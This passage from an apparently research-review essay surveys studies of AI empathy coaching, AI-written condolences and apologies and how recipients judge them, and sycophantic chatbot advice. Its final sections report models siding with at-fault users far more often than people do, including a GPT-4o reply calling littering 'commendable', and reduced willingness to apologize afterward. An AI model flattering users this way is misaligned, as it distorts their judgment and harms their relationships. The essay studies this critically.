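Coaching improved all six behaviors. The effect was largest for inviting the other person to say more (0.59 standard deviations) and avoiding unrequested advice (0.57), and smallest for not turning the conversation to oneself (0.22). The videos reduced advice-giving almost as much as the coach did, so people can learn some of this from another human in a minute and a half.

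Participants also did more than repeat the coach's lines, reusing a full recommended phrase in only 1.3 percent of conversations in the group that had the coach alone. Their messages did not get longer, and they spent about as much time on them as before. The coached participants do not seem to have started writing like a chatbot. When Kumar and colleagues ran AI-detection software on 50 conversations from each group, it flagged 6 percent of the participants' side in the coached group and 14 percent in the practice-only group.

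The practice-only group matters for Vallor's argument from practice. These people learned almost nothing measurable from three conversations about bereavement, illness or trouble at work when nobody told them how they had done. Twenty minutes is very little practice compared with a lifetime of friendships, so the result doesn't refute her. But it suggests that how much people learn from comforting others depends heavily on feedback, which they rarely get when they write condolence letters.

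### Teaching to the test

GPT-4o played the troubled person, coached the participants and scored the results. The researchers built the coach around the six behaviors they used for scoring, so the coached group, unlike the practice-only group, had in effect seen the scoring criteria.

Kumar and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores with 150 human raters, who read pairs of conversations and chose the one that would make a troubled person feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, the raters chose the higher-scored conversation about half the time, as they would by chance. When the scores differed by ten points, they chose it 93 percent of the time, so the scores do reflect something people value.

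But coaching raised scores by only 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer a coached reply about two-thirds of the time, which looks a little high. The curve they fitted to the raters' choices gives 51 percent for a one-point difference and 65 percent for a five-point difference, which puts a 2.9-point difference at about 58 percent. The raters' task was also designed to check the scoring. The researchers selected conversations to cover the full range of scores and did not ask anyone to compare coached with uncoached people directly.

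The whole experiment took about 20 minutes, with no test a week or a month later. It concerned strangers and colleagues, and Kumar et al. acknowledge that they did not examine couples, relatives or close friends, who can draw on shared memories. Ruth might learn from the coach to ask Tom an open question, but the coach can't tell her that he hates being asked how he is coping.

AI coaching seems to quickly improve what people write to a simulated stranger, but it is not known whether a real person would notice any difference a month later.

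### Feeling empathy and expressing it

Before the conversations, participants filled in questionnaires about how empathetic they were. Their answers explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in the scores for their replies. People who described themselves as very sensitive to others wrote no better replies than people who didn't.

They were also poor judges of their own performance. Afterward, 87 percent thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o's ratings were that high in only 9 percent of cases. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74 and 18 percent. GPT-4o's scoring may have been too strict, and Kumar and colleagues note that real recipients are often satisfied when someone clearly wants to comfort them. But strict scoring alone wouldn't explain why people who rated themselves highly scored hardly any better than those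 who didn't. For showing understanding, self-ratings explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in scores.

Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone but can't put it into words. The questionnaires measured only what people believed about themselves, so the experiment can't rule out that those who truly felt more also wrote better. Even so, the experiment shows why asking people whether they still care can't detect the loss described in step 3. Ruth could lose much of her skill with words but feel as strongly for Tom as ever, and honestly report that nothing had changed.

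The human ratings also bear on step 3. The raters had no training and came from the same online recruitment service as the participants, many of whom wrote poor replies. But when the researchers pooled the raters' choices into rankings, these closely matched GPT-4o's scores (rank correlation .75). People who write clumsy condolences may therefore still recognize good ones, which is closer to what alignment requires of them. If so, ghostwriting could make people's letters worse without reducing their ability to judge replies.

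That conclusion needs some caution because pooling hides individuals who chose badly, and nobody tested how well the raters could comfort someone. The raters had also presumably spent years giving and receiving comfort without AI, unlike a generation that had always delegated it.

### When practice makes people less empathetic

Practice with an AI can also have bad effects. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novice counselors chatted with simulated patients, including a lonely man at Christmas and a veteran trying to see his children. All practiced for 20 minutes between a first and a final test conversation. Half also received AI feedback, which pointed out strengths in their messages and suggested alternatives to the weaker ones.

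A classifier measured the share of each counselor's messages that showed strong empathy. That share fell by 9.6 percentage points among counselors who only practiced and rose by 5.4 points among those who also received feedback, though this increase could have been due to chance. The 15-point difference between the groups was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.72 standard deviations.

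The final test used a different simulated patient from the first, which could explain part of the fall. That change would have affected both groups, however, so it can't explain the gap between them. The safest conclusion is that feedback kept empathy higher than it would otherwise have been. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how either kind of practice compares with rehearsing with another student.

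Louie and colleagues suggest that the simulated patients' reactions caused the fall. The patients tended to doubt any advice they received, and both groups learned to give bad advice less often. But the patients reacted much the same to a warm reply as to a flat one, so counselors without feedback had no reason to keep being warm. Many of them kept looking for solutions. In self-assessments afterward, 48 percent of the group without feedback listed their suggestions as something they had done well, compared with 14 percent of the group with feedback.

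The practice-only group also became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings as their use of empathy fell. Kumar's participants misjudged themselves too, so self-confidence seems to be a poor sign of skill in comforting people.

The practice-only group in Lend an Ear showed no similar decline, perhaps because its simulated partners were told to act like people who wanted to be heard. Designers of practice tools therefore need to make their simulated people react to coldness as well as kindness. Ordinary assistants are a bigger worry because most stay pleasant however curtly the user writes. Someone who talks to one for hours every week might learn that warmth makes no difference. Louie and colleagues did not test this, and their practice session was short, but their explanation implies it could happen.

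### Help with the words

Some tools fall between coaching and full delegation because they help a person while she is comforting someone. Peer supporters, who have experience of a problem but aren't therapists, have tried several of these tools. An article by the Association for Psychological Science describes a study on a mental health platform in which AI suggested improvements to supporters' messages. Readers often rated the resulting messages as more empathic than those that people wrote alone. This doesn't show that the supporters became better at comforting people. To show that, the researchers would have had to test them again without the suggestions.

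Louie and colleagues cite research in which suggestions during a task distracted learners or made them overly reliant. The suggestions sometimes left learners worse off once the help stopped, so the team's own system comments only after a counselor has sent a message. The contrast between hints and answers in mathematics teaching is consistent with these findings.

*PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write supportive replies in online mental health communities. The tool made these replies easier to write, and participants rated the ones they submitted highly for empathy and connection. They felt more ownership of a reply when they had started and directed the writing, regardless of how much of the text came from the AI. Ruth could therefore accept most of a draft and still feel the letter was hers, if she had decided what it should be about.

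The paper also separates the effort of composing a reply from other kinds, such as attending to the person, deciding what to tell them and connecting their experience with one's own. Composing is the easiest of these to give up without losing much. A supporter who types slowly or struggles with spelling gains a good deal from help with the words and still has to think about the person. But it is hard to hand over only the wording. Ruth often works out what she wants to tell Tom by trying to write it, so an assistant that drafts the letter may also do some of her thinking. *PeerPen*'s ratings of finished replies can't measure how often that happens.

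Peer supporters seem to want roughly this division of labor. In the interviews for *I'm Not Able to Be There for You* (2026), some welcomed AI that could draft editable templates, suggest phrases or summarize earlier conversations. Several would let it keep a mildly distressed person company until a human was free. Some firmly rejected using it in place of a human in complex or dangerous cases. These are stated preferences, and people can easily act against them, as the chess students did.

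Help with wording can even give people practice at empathy that they would not otherwise get. *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) describes the work of the psychologist Amit Goldenberg, who says that hotline volunteers sometimes freeze when a conversation becomes too dark, and end it because they don't know what to say. He suggests that an AI could offer them a sentence. A volunteer who stays on the line because of that sentence gets more practice at comforting someone.

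Goldenberg's evidence for the idea comes from experiments on reframing, which means helping someone see a bad event in a less painful way. If a friend forgot someone's birthday dinner, for example, a helper might suggest that she probably had a busy week. GPT-4's suggestions beat about 80 percent of those that people wrote, though part of the advantage disappeared when readers knew the source. In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people trained in the technique, in a larger set of studies with 3,740 participants. Despite the headline of Sidik's article, the experiments it describes did not involve caregivers. They show that an AI can produce a useful sentence, but not whether a frightened volunteer would use it well or learn from it.

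### Which uses build skill

Whether AI help builds skill seems to depend largely on when it arrives. In the experiments by Kumar and Louie, people first had to find their own words, then got feedback that gave them a reason to change what they did next. A suggestion that comes before the person has tried can improve the message, but no experiment here shows that it builds the writer's skill. In Shastry and Gray's last two studies, people put less effort into comforting someone the AI had already comforted.

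The order in which Ruth works therefore matters. She practices with feedback if she writes to Tom first and then asks the assistant which lines might hurt him. If she asks for a draft and polishes it, she saves effort and may learn from the example, but she skips the attempt that would have shown her where she was going wrong. People can use the same assistant either way, so surveys that count only how many people use AI for personal messages can't measure how much practice they lose.

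The coaching experiments measured skill and found gains, while the offloading studies measured willingness and found a drop. A person could become better at comforting others and still do it less often. But skill and willingness may be connected. In Cameron's study, people stopped avoiding empathy when invented feedback led them to believe they were good at it. If honest coaching has the same effect, it could offset some offloading. But coaching could also show people that they are worse at comforting than they had thought, which might discourage them.

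Medical schools are now running longer trials that could help settle how durable the gains are. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, randomly assigned students to AI simulation or conventional training and tracked their communication skills over an academic year. In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, the comparison group practiced with human actors for the same two hours, which separates the effect of the AI from the effect of practice. Students in both trials expect to be examined on how they talk to patients. An equivalent trial for step 2 would randomly assign people to draft their own personal messages or have an assistant draft them, and after a year have each person talk in person with someone in distress, without an assistant.

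## Studies of AI-written condolences, apologies and words of support

Most research on AI-written personal messages has studied recipients rather than senders. One incident suggests why recipients care who writes the messages. In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students and injured five at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students. The email called the shootings a "tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other." Small print at the bottom credited the text to ChatGPT.

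The student newspaper reported the note, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). The next day Nicole Joseph, an associate dean who had signed the email, apologized for "poor judgment". Joseph stood by the email's message but wrote that using ChatGPT "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values. Joseph and an assistant dean stepped back from their work with the office during an investigation. Without the note, there would probably have been no apology or investigation.

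### Why effort counts in a condolence

Many people who would dislike an AI-written condolence will sign a sympathy card with a printed verse. Radu, in *When Is Emotion “Real”?*, points out that people assume a human wrote the verse, and that everyone knows what sending a card means. Visible effort also matters. A handwritten note shows that the sender took time, even if the words are plain, and many people buy blank cards so they can add a personal memory.

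Signaling theory, from economics, gives a more general explanation. A signal is more credible when it is costly, meaning that the sender gives up something such as time or money to send it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, list three qualities that make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, easy to verify and requires some sacrifice. A handwritten apology does better than a text message on all three. AI weakens all three for anything typed, because it can produce a detailed, personal letter in seconds and readers can rarely tell. A reader who can't distinguish a letter that took an evening from one that took a minute learns less from either.

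That leaves open whether Tom would take an AI-written letter as a sign that Ruth is cold, or just as weaker evidence that she is warm. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested this in two studies with 399 people (*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, 2025). In one, participants imagined getting a message from a friend, John, after a neighborhood event had gone badly. John either apologized or blamed them, and some participants saw a label saying that AI had helped with parts of the message. All participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write that way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. For example, ratings of 8 and 2 give 0.8, strong evidence of warmth, while equal ratings give 0.5, no evidence either way.

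The label made the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the blame weaker evidence of coldness. In the second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame. Tom would therefore probably not decide that Ruth is heartless, but he would know less about how much she cares.

*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people questioned the authenticity of AI-written messages more when the messages were positive than when they were negative. If this pattern holds, kind messages will lose more credibility than hostile ones as AI writing spreads.

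### How many people have AI write their messages

Figures on AI ghostwriting are scarce. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, 46 percent of 647 Americans said they had used generative AI to write messages in the previous two weeks, but that covers messages of all kinds, including condolences and emails to suppliers. The researchers recruited people who take online studies, so the figure is almost certainly too high for the population as a whole. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, an ABC News article, reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which only 49 percent had ever used a chatbot and 24 percent used one daily. The 46 percent figure is also nearly two years old, and may be too low today for people who take online studies.

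People may underreport their most personal uses of AI in surveys, because guilt gives them a reason to keep quiet. The artist Olivia Tai has set up a box in several American cities where passersby can confess their AI secrets anonymously. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) quotes one confession: "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." The same article describes experiments by Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behavior, in which people felt guilty about using AI for personal messages, mainly because it seemed dishonest. Those who had used AI before felt as guilty as those who hadn't.

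Step 1 also depends on what people would have written without help. Radu suggests that AI could help people express care when they would otherwise say nothing. Other likely users are couples who don't share a first language and people with dyslexia. Here AI may displace very little emotional labor, and might even create some if a first message leads to a conversation. Many people clearly use AI to write messages, but nobody has measured how many of those messages replace expressions of care that the sender would have written alone.

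### When the recipient knows

Khadpe and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which senders of condolences and invitations seemed less warm when their messages appeared to be AI-assisted. Glikson and Asscher's *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* reports three studies in which participants read about a conflict at work. Participants found a colleague's apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, if the colleague had used AI to write it.

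*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) draws on 990 evaluations of writers, made by 261 people across six kinds of writing. Learning that AI had been involved generally made readers see the writers as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and the declines were steepest in social and interpersonal writing. Readers mentioned a loss of sincerity and effort, and some thought AI was out of place in such writing.

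People judge senders more harshly for using AI even when the senders only get help from it and say so. A University of Guelph article describes research by Scott Claessens in which senders took ideas and feedback from AI, copied nothing word for word and disclosed this. For love letters, wedding vows and apologies, participants still thought these senders less moral, warm and authentic than senders who hadn't used AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found a penalty, both for messages written with AI's help and for those written entirely by AI.

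The penalty Glikson and Asscher found was smaller, however, when AI only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. They think this is because the final wording stayed close to what the person meant. That fits Claessens's result if recipients care more about who decided what to say than about who typed it. Ruth still decides whether to mention the last time she saw Tom's wife if AI only corrects her spelling, but she hands over part of that decision if she asks it for ideas. She gets practice by making such decisions herself, so recipients seem to penalize roughly the kinds of help that would be risky under Vallor's argument.

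In nearly all these experiments, participants imagine the sender. When a letter comes from a real friend of many years, the recipient has plenty of other evidence of how much the friend cares, so learning that AI wrote it might hardly change the recipient's opinion. It might also hurt more than it would coming from a stranger, because the recipient expected better. Ratings of fictional colleagues can't show which reaction is more likely.

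The penalty may also fade. Radu notes that printed greeting cards were once new, and in Nakano's study people who knew more about AI minded its use less. If the penalty does disappear, it might be because people have stopped expecting effort from their friends, or because they have found other signs of effort, such as a phone call. Only the first explanation would suggest a change in how much people value one another's care.

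### When nobody mentions AI

Outside experiments, recipients seldom learn how a message was written. Zhu and Molnar tested what difference this makes. Each participant read an email in one of four imagined situations, some personal and some at work, and gave their impression of the sender. One group was told that AI had generated the message, another that the sender had written it alone, and a third only that either was possible. A fourth was told nothing, as in ordinary life.

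People who knew AI had generated the message formed much worse impressions of the sender. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar reports that they used words such as "lazy" and "insincere", while people who believed a person had written the same text used words such as "genuine" and "thoughtful". But participants who were told nothing about who wrote the message judged the sender almost exactly as favorably as those who were told a human wrote it.

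A simple formula gives an idea of how little they suspected. If readers took the possibility of AI into account, their impression of a sender should be an average weighted by probability:

I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

Here I_U is readers' impression of a sender who may or may not have used AI. I_H and I_AI are their impressions of a sender who certainly wrote the message and one who certainly used AI, and p_H and p_AI are the chances of each. For example, if readers give a known human writer 8 out of 10 and a known AI user 4 (invented numbers), a reader who thinks the chances are even should give 6. Participants who got no information in effect gave the full 8, as though the chance of AI use were close to zero. Even participants whom the researchers had reminded of the possibility formed overly positive impressions.

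Their trust is more reasonable than it looks. The 46 percent figure is the share of people who had used AI, not the share of messages written with it, and most of those people presumably wrote many other messages themselves. If AI writes one personal message in 20, the right rating in this example is 7.8, which is hard to distinguish from 8.

PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports that Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months later to see whether growing familiarity with AI had made people warier. The two experiments had more than 1,300 participants in total. Those who used AI at least every other day penalized someone they knew had used AI slightly less than others did, but were no more suspicious when nobody mentioned AI.

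*Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research that seems to conflict with this. People in that research thought others relied on AI for communication much more than they did themselves. The two results could both be true, since someone may believe that everybody else uses ChatGPT for emails and still not think of it when reading a kind note from a friend.

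Senders therefore have little reason to disclose that they used AI. Participants in the study by Sahebi and colleagues considered disclosure important, but rated messages lower when they included it. Hiding AI use is also risky. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI-written apologies, cites 13 experiments on AI use at work, in which people trusted a colleague less for admitting it, but least of all when someone else exposed it. The sender does best by saying nothing, provided the recipient never finds out. Since recipients rarely suspect anything, their disapproval does little to discourage ghostwriting, however strong it is in experiments.

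### Suspicion that spreads to other messages

Trust may change quickly once people start to think about AI. Lee describes two preregistered experiments from *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity*, which Cao and Li published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. The participants, mostly Chinese university students aged 18 to 24, played a teacher. In the first experiment, 546 participants read a student's apology, and in the second, 561 read a letter of thanks. The message had a clear sign that AI had been involved, an ambiguous sign or none.

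Messages with a sign of AI seemed less sincere, and a clear sign lowered sincerity ratings more than an ambiguous one. Setting aside the other factors in each experiment, the signs accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in those ratings for apologies and 9 percent for thanks. Social scientists usually regard effects of that size as medium or larger.

Participants then read another message that carried no sign of AI. Those who had watched a 90-second video at the start about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of this message too, and their suspicion made it seem less sincere. In the experiment on thanks, suspicion also made them less inclined to return the gratitude.

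The name of the effect refers to an older finding, the replicant effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes it as a loss of trust in AI-written content when readers believe that some of what they see comes from AI and some doesn't. Cao and Li's results suggest that the doubt can carry over from one message to the next. If Tom discovers that Ruth's letter came from an assistant, he may wonder whether his neighbor's letter did too, even if the neighbor spent all evening writing it.

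Zhu and Molnar's reminder that a message might be AI-generated had much less effect than Cao and Li's video. A video is more vivid than a sentence of instructions, and teachers have particular reason to suspect students of using AI. The Chinese participants were also young and playing a role, so the result may not apply to letters between old friends.

These experiments concern trust between people, which is distinct from the ability to comfort others. But a loss of trust could eventually lead people to practice comforting each other less. If a carefully written letter earns no more credit than a generated one, people have less reason to write carefully. And if recipients respond less warmly, friends have fewer occasions to care for each other. The nearest thing to evidence for the second possibility is the participants' reluctance to return thanks, but they were only saying how they would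 respond to an imaginary student.

### The same comfort with a different label

Other experiments study emotional support that comes directly from AI rather than through a friend. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people in several countries. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes the method. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-generated reply. The replies were equivalent, but half the participants believed theirs came from another participant and half knew it came from AI.

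People found the replies less empathic when they believed AI had written them. They seem willing to believe that AI understands them, but not that it cares. In one set of studies, researchers prompted the AI to emphasize a particular component of empathy. Telling people that a reply came from AI made almost no difference when the reply mainly showed understanding of what the person felt, but did make a difference when the reply expressed shared feeling or a wish to help.

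Festor and colleagues found a much weaker effect. They showed participants advice for a friend facing a possible breakup, and varied both who wrote it and who they said had written it. The table gives average ratings out of 5 from their first experiment, which had 641 participants.

| What people rated | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label | AI text, human label | AI text, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
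| Satisfaction with the advice | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Recognizing feelings | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Sharing feelings | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Wanting to help | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

Every rating was lower under the AI label, but never by more than 0.22 points, and none of the label's effects met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. The advice's true source mattered more than its label. People preferred the AI's texts on every measure except sharing feelings, where the difference was small and could have been due to chance. But Festor and colleagues had chosen the 50 most human-sounding texts from each source, and GPT-4 had been instructed to sound human, so everyday AI replies might do less well.

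The two teams probably disagree because Rubin's participants had told someone about their own troubles, while Festor's were reading advice meant for somebody else. Research on closeness shows a similar split. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than humans did, but only when it was labelled as human. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (Dubé, 2026), 307 people read answers from a possible partner's dating profile, and the label made no significant difference. People reading a profile haven't confided anything, so they have less reason to care whether anyone is listening.

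For that reason, outside judges may be poor substitutes for the people who need comfort. Someone who compares two replies to a stranger's troubles is in the position of Festor's participants, and can prefer the better-written reply without noticing what the stranger would miss if no person had written it.

Support from AI sometimes helps people more than support from a human. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on support after small hurts such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged after receiving support from AI than from a human, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from AI, so it exceeded their expectations more often than humans did, which made its support seem more effective.

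The human supporters in these studies were strangers or coworkers, not close friends. Raveendhran and Foulk measured the effects immediately and relied on self-reports. They also acknowledge that people's expectations of AI may change as they get used to it. If Ruth comes to expect warmth from her assistant every night, it will surprise her less often.

### A well-liked template

AI replies may score well partly because they follow a pattern that people like. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues divided supportive writing into ten tactics, such as validating someone's feelings and paraphrasing what they have said. They compared 3,265 replies from six AI models with 1,290 written by people.

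A single template, a set sequence of tactics, matched 83 to 90 percent of the AI replies and 60 to 83 percent of the replies that the researchers had set aside for checking. When a reply matched, the template covered most of it. People's replies were more varied.

Human condolences follow conventions too. Almost everyone writes "I'm so sorry for your loss", and a familiar form can help people who are afraid of writing the wrong thing. A single reply that validates the reader's grief and then paraphrases it may seem attentive, and most experiments show each participant only a few replies. A bereaved person who receives a dozen such letters in a week might become suspicious, or feel that nobody had thought about them in particular. Experiments in which participants judge replies one at a time would miss this.

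The template could also affect what people expect. If most of the sympathy Ruth reads has the same structure, she may start to judge letters by whether they have it. An awkward letter with a good memory in it would then seem worse to her than a smooth letter with no memories. Gueorguieva and colleagues didn't test whether readers' standards change. If standards do change, step 3 could happen through what people read, even among those who never delegate anything. Training rewards replies that raters approve of, so a popular template is likely to become more common.

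### What people choose

*Do people want empathy from AI?* describes studies in which participants chose whether to receive support from a human or an AI, rather than having researchers choose for them. Some participants imagined situations such as a rejected marriage proposal, and others described real troubles. They then rated the reply they received from their chosen source. The human replies came from amateurs and experts, including crisis responders.

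People generally chose to get replies from humans, but those who chose AI rated the replies they received as more empathic, and felt more heard, than those who chose humans. Because participants picked their own group, part of the difference may come from people who already liked AI. People have also tended to favor AI replies in experiments that hide the source, which suggests that the replies themselves explain some of the difference.

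Rubin and colleagues offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a delayed human one. Many people chose to wait, expecting a human to care more and to relieve their loneliness. Some waited just for a human to read what they had written, even though they would get no reply.

The preference for humans is some evidence against step 1, at least for AI support. But people in these experiments could choose a human by clicking a button and waiting, whereas Ruth has to wake her sister, admit that she needs help and perhaps hear that she is partly to blame. If AI also turns out to be more comforting than she expected, her preference for a human could weaken with use. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because they measured people's choices on a single occasion.

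### What happens to the sender

Recipients may feel less comforted and friends may trust each other less even if no one loses the ability to care. Only research on senders could show such a loss, and little exists. None of the studies reported here had people send AI-written messages and then measured how close they felt to the recipient, how well they wrote unaided or how well they comforted someone in person. The research on condolences and apologies therefore doesn't test steps 2 and 3.

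The philosophers Ten-Herng Lai and Alfred Archer argue that such a loss is likely. According to StudyFinds' *AI Flirting Tools On Dating Apps Can Weaken Emotional Skills* (2026), they think people who have AI write their apologies, breakup texts and flirtatious messages may skip the work of finding out what they feel. For example, someone who snapped at her sister may not know whether she is sorry for snapping, or only sorry that her sister is upset, until she tries to put it into words. This resembles Hochschild's deep acting, since the writing changes or clarifies the feeling. Despite the headline, Lai and Archer are making a philosophical argument and did not measure anyone's emotional skills.

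A study by Osborne and Bailey, described by Festor and colleagues, comes closer to measuring an effect on the writer. People wrote advice themselves, then saw ChatGPT's, and afterward rated their own as less authentic. Such comparisons could lower the confidence that mattered in Cameron's experiments, but the lower ratings don't necessarily mean that people became less willing to write again.

Using AI could also affect what writers remember about their work. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), 184 people came up with and developed ideas, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were less likely to identify correctly where an idea or text had come from if they had used AI. The tasks weren't personal letters, and people may remember more about a letter to a bereaved friend. But if Ruth forgets how much of her letter to Tom the assistant wrote, she may overestimate what she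 can do without it. Researchers studying whether people like her lose skill would therefore need to save the drafts, because a year later she might not remember accurately which letters she wrote herself.

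## Experiments on AI advice and people's judgment of others

Someone may ask an AI assistant whether she owes an apology before asking it to write one. The answer could change how fairly she judges the other person, even if she writes the apology herself. The Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng became interested in such advice when undergraduates told her that their peers were asking AI for relationship advice and using it to draft breakup texts (Daniel, 2026, *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict*).

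### How often assistants side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts about personal conflicts and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

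The gap is wider than that figure suggests, because the figure seems to be in percentage points. People approved of the user's actions in 39 percent of the advice requests. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* notes that even the least approving model's rate was 38 points higher. The average model's rate was 48 points higher than people's, or about 87 percent.

Cheng and colleagues took the posts about conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly, and used only posts where the vote went against the writer. The models' replies still sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average, though The Decoder reports a range from 18 percent for Google's Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen. In one case, someone had left trash hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to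 such parks should take their trash home, while GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum, without knowing that readers had voted against the writer. They read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The chatbot that took their side approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

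Participants rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, improving the situation or changing their behavior, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares participants who received approval with those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
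| Imagined conflict (2a) | 804 | Warm or machine-like wording | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict (2b) | 801 | Whether the reply carried a human or an AI label | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat (3) | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval.

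The New York Times' *Seeking a sounding board beware the eager to please chatbot* (2026) describes one participant who had fought with his partner about talking to his ex-girlfriend. He first admitted that he might be downplaying his partner's feelings. After a few messages, he decided that she was in the wrong and that her anger was a red flag.

One possible reason for such changes is that the approving replies included the other person's perspective less often. Warmer wording did not significantly change participants' judgments of the conflict. Neither did the label on the reply, although people trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI. The effect of approving replies was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often called the approving chatbot "fair" or "honest".

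Participants also rated approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the source of those replies more, and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it in two of the experiments.

### Why this matters for step 3

To rate advice about Ruth's quarrel with her sister fairly, a person has to consider the sister's side. The experiments show that talking with a flattering AI can make people judge a conflict more in their own favor, and that they think highly of the advice that does this. If Ruth rates the assistant's answers herself, her ratings could be used in training.

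However, participants judged their own conflicts, real or imagined, whereas hired raters mostly judge other people's. Someone who has become surer that she was right to leave her brother off a guest list may still judge a stranger's quarrel fairly. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the effect extends to other people's conflicts. They also measured judgments right after one short exchange, while step 3 requires a lasting change.

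The main measure of repair was what participants intended to do. The letters are closer to actual behavior, but nobody checked whether participants later apologized. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chat, so some participants may have had good reason to feel more confident, and some who planned to apologize after the disapproving chat may have had nothing to apologize for.

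The experiments also don't support step 2, because they vary flattery, not delegation. The same words were equally effective when labeled as coming from a human, so a flattering friend could have a similar effect. Stanford University (2026) quotes Cheng's worry that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, but the experiments did not measure skill. Flattery could still reduce practice indirectly, since Ruth won't write an apology at all if an assistant convinces her that her sister was oversensitive.

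### Compared with whom?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline in a letter to *Science*, which had published the experiments. In the letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng accepted that flattering replies made people less willing to make amends. But Meng objected that online comments may not reflect real social life, in which people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic.

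In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had compared AI with outsiders who had no stake in the conflict, and they got a similar result with paid online workers in place of Reddit readers. They called it an open question whether close friends would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

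That question matters for Ruth because her best friend might say Ruth's sister has always been difficult, which is no fairer than the chatbot's answer. If the assistant replaces that friend, Ruth's judgment may end up no worse than before.

The experiments also had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without such a comparison group, the differences in the table could come from flattery making people more self-righteous, disapproval making them humbler, or both.

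In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this criticism and report an experiment with a control group that had no AI. They gave each of 1,500 participants 10 of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with another person. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted the reverse.

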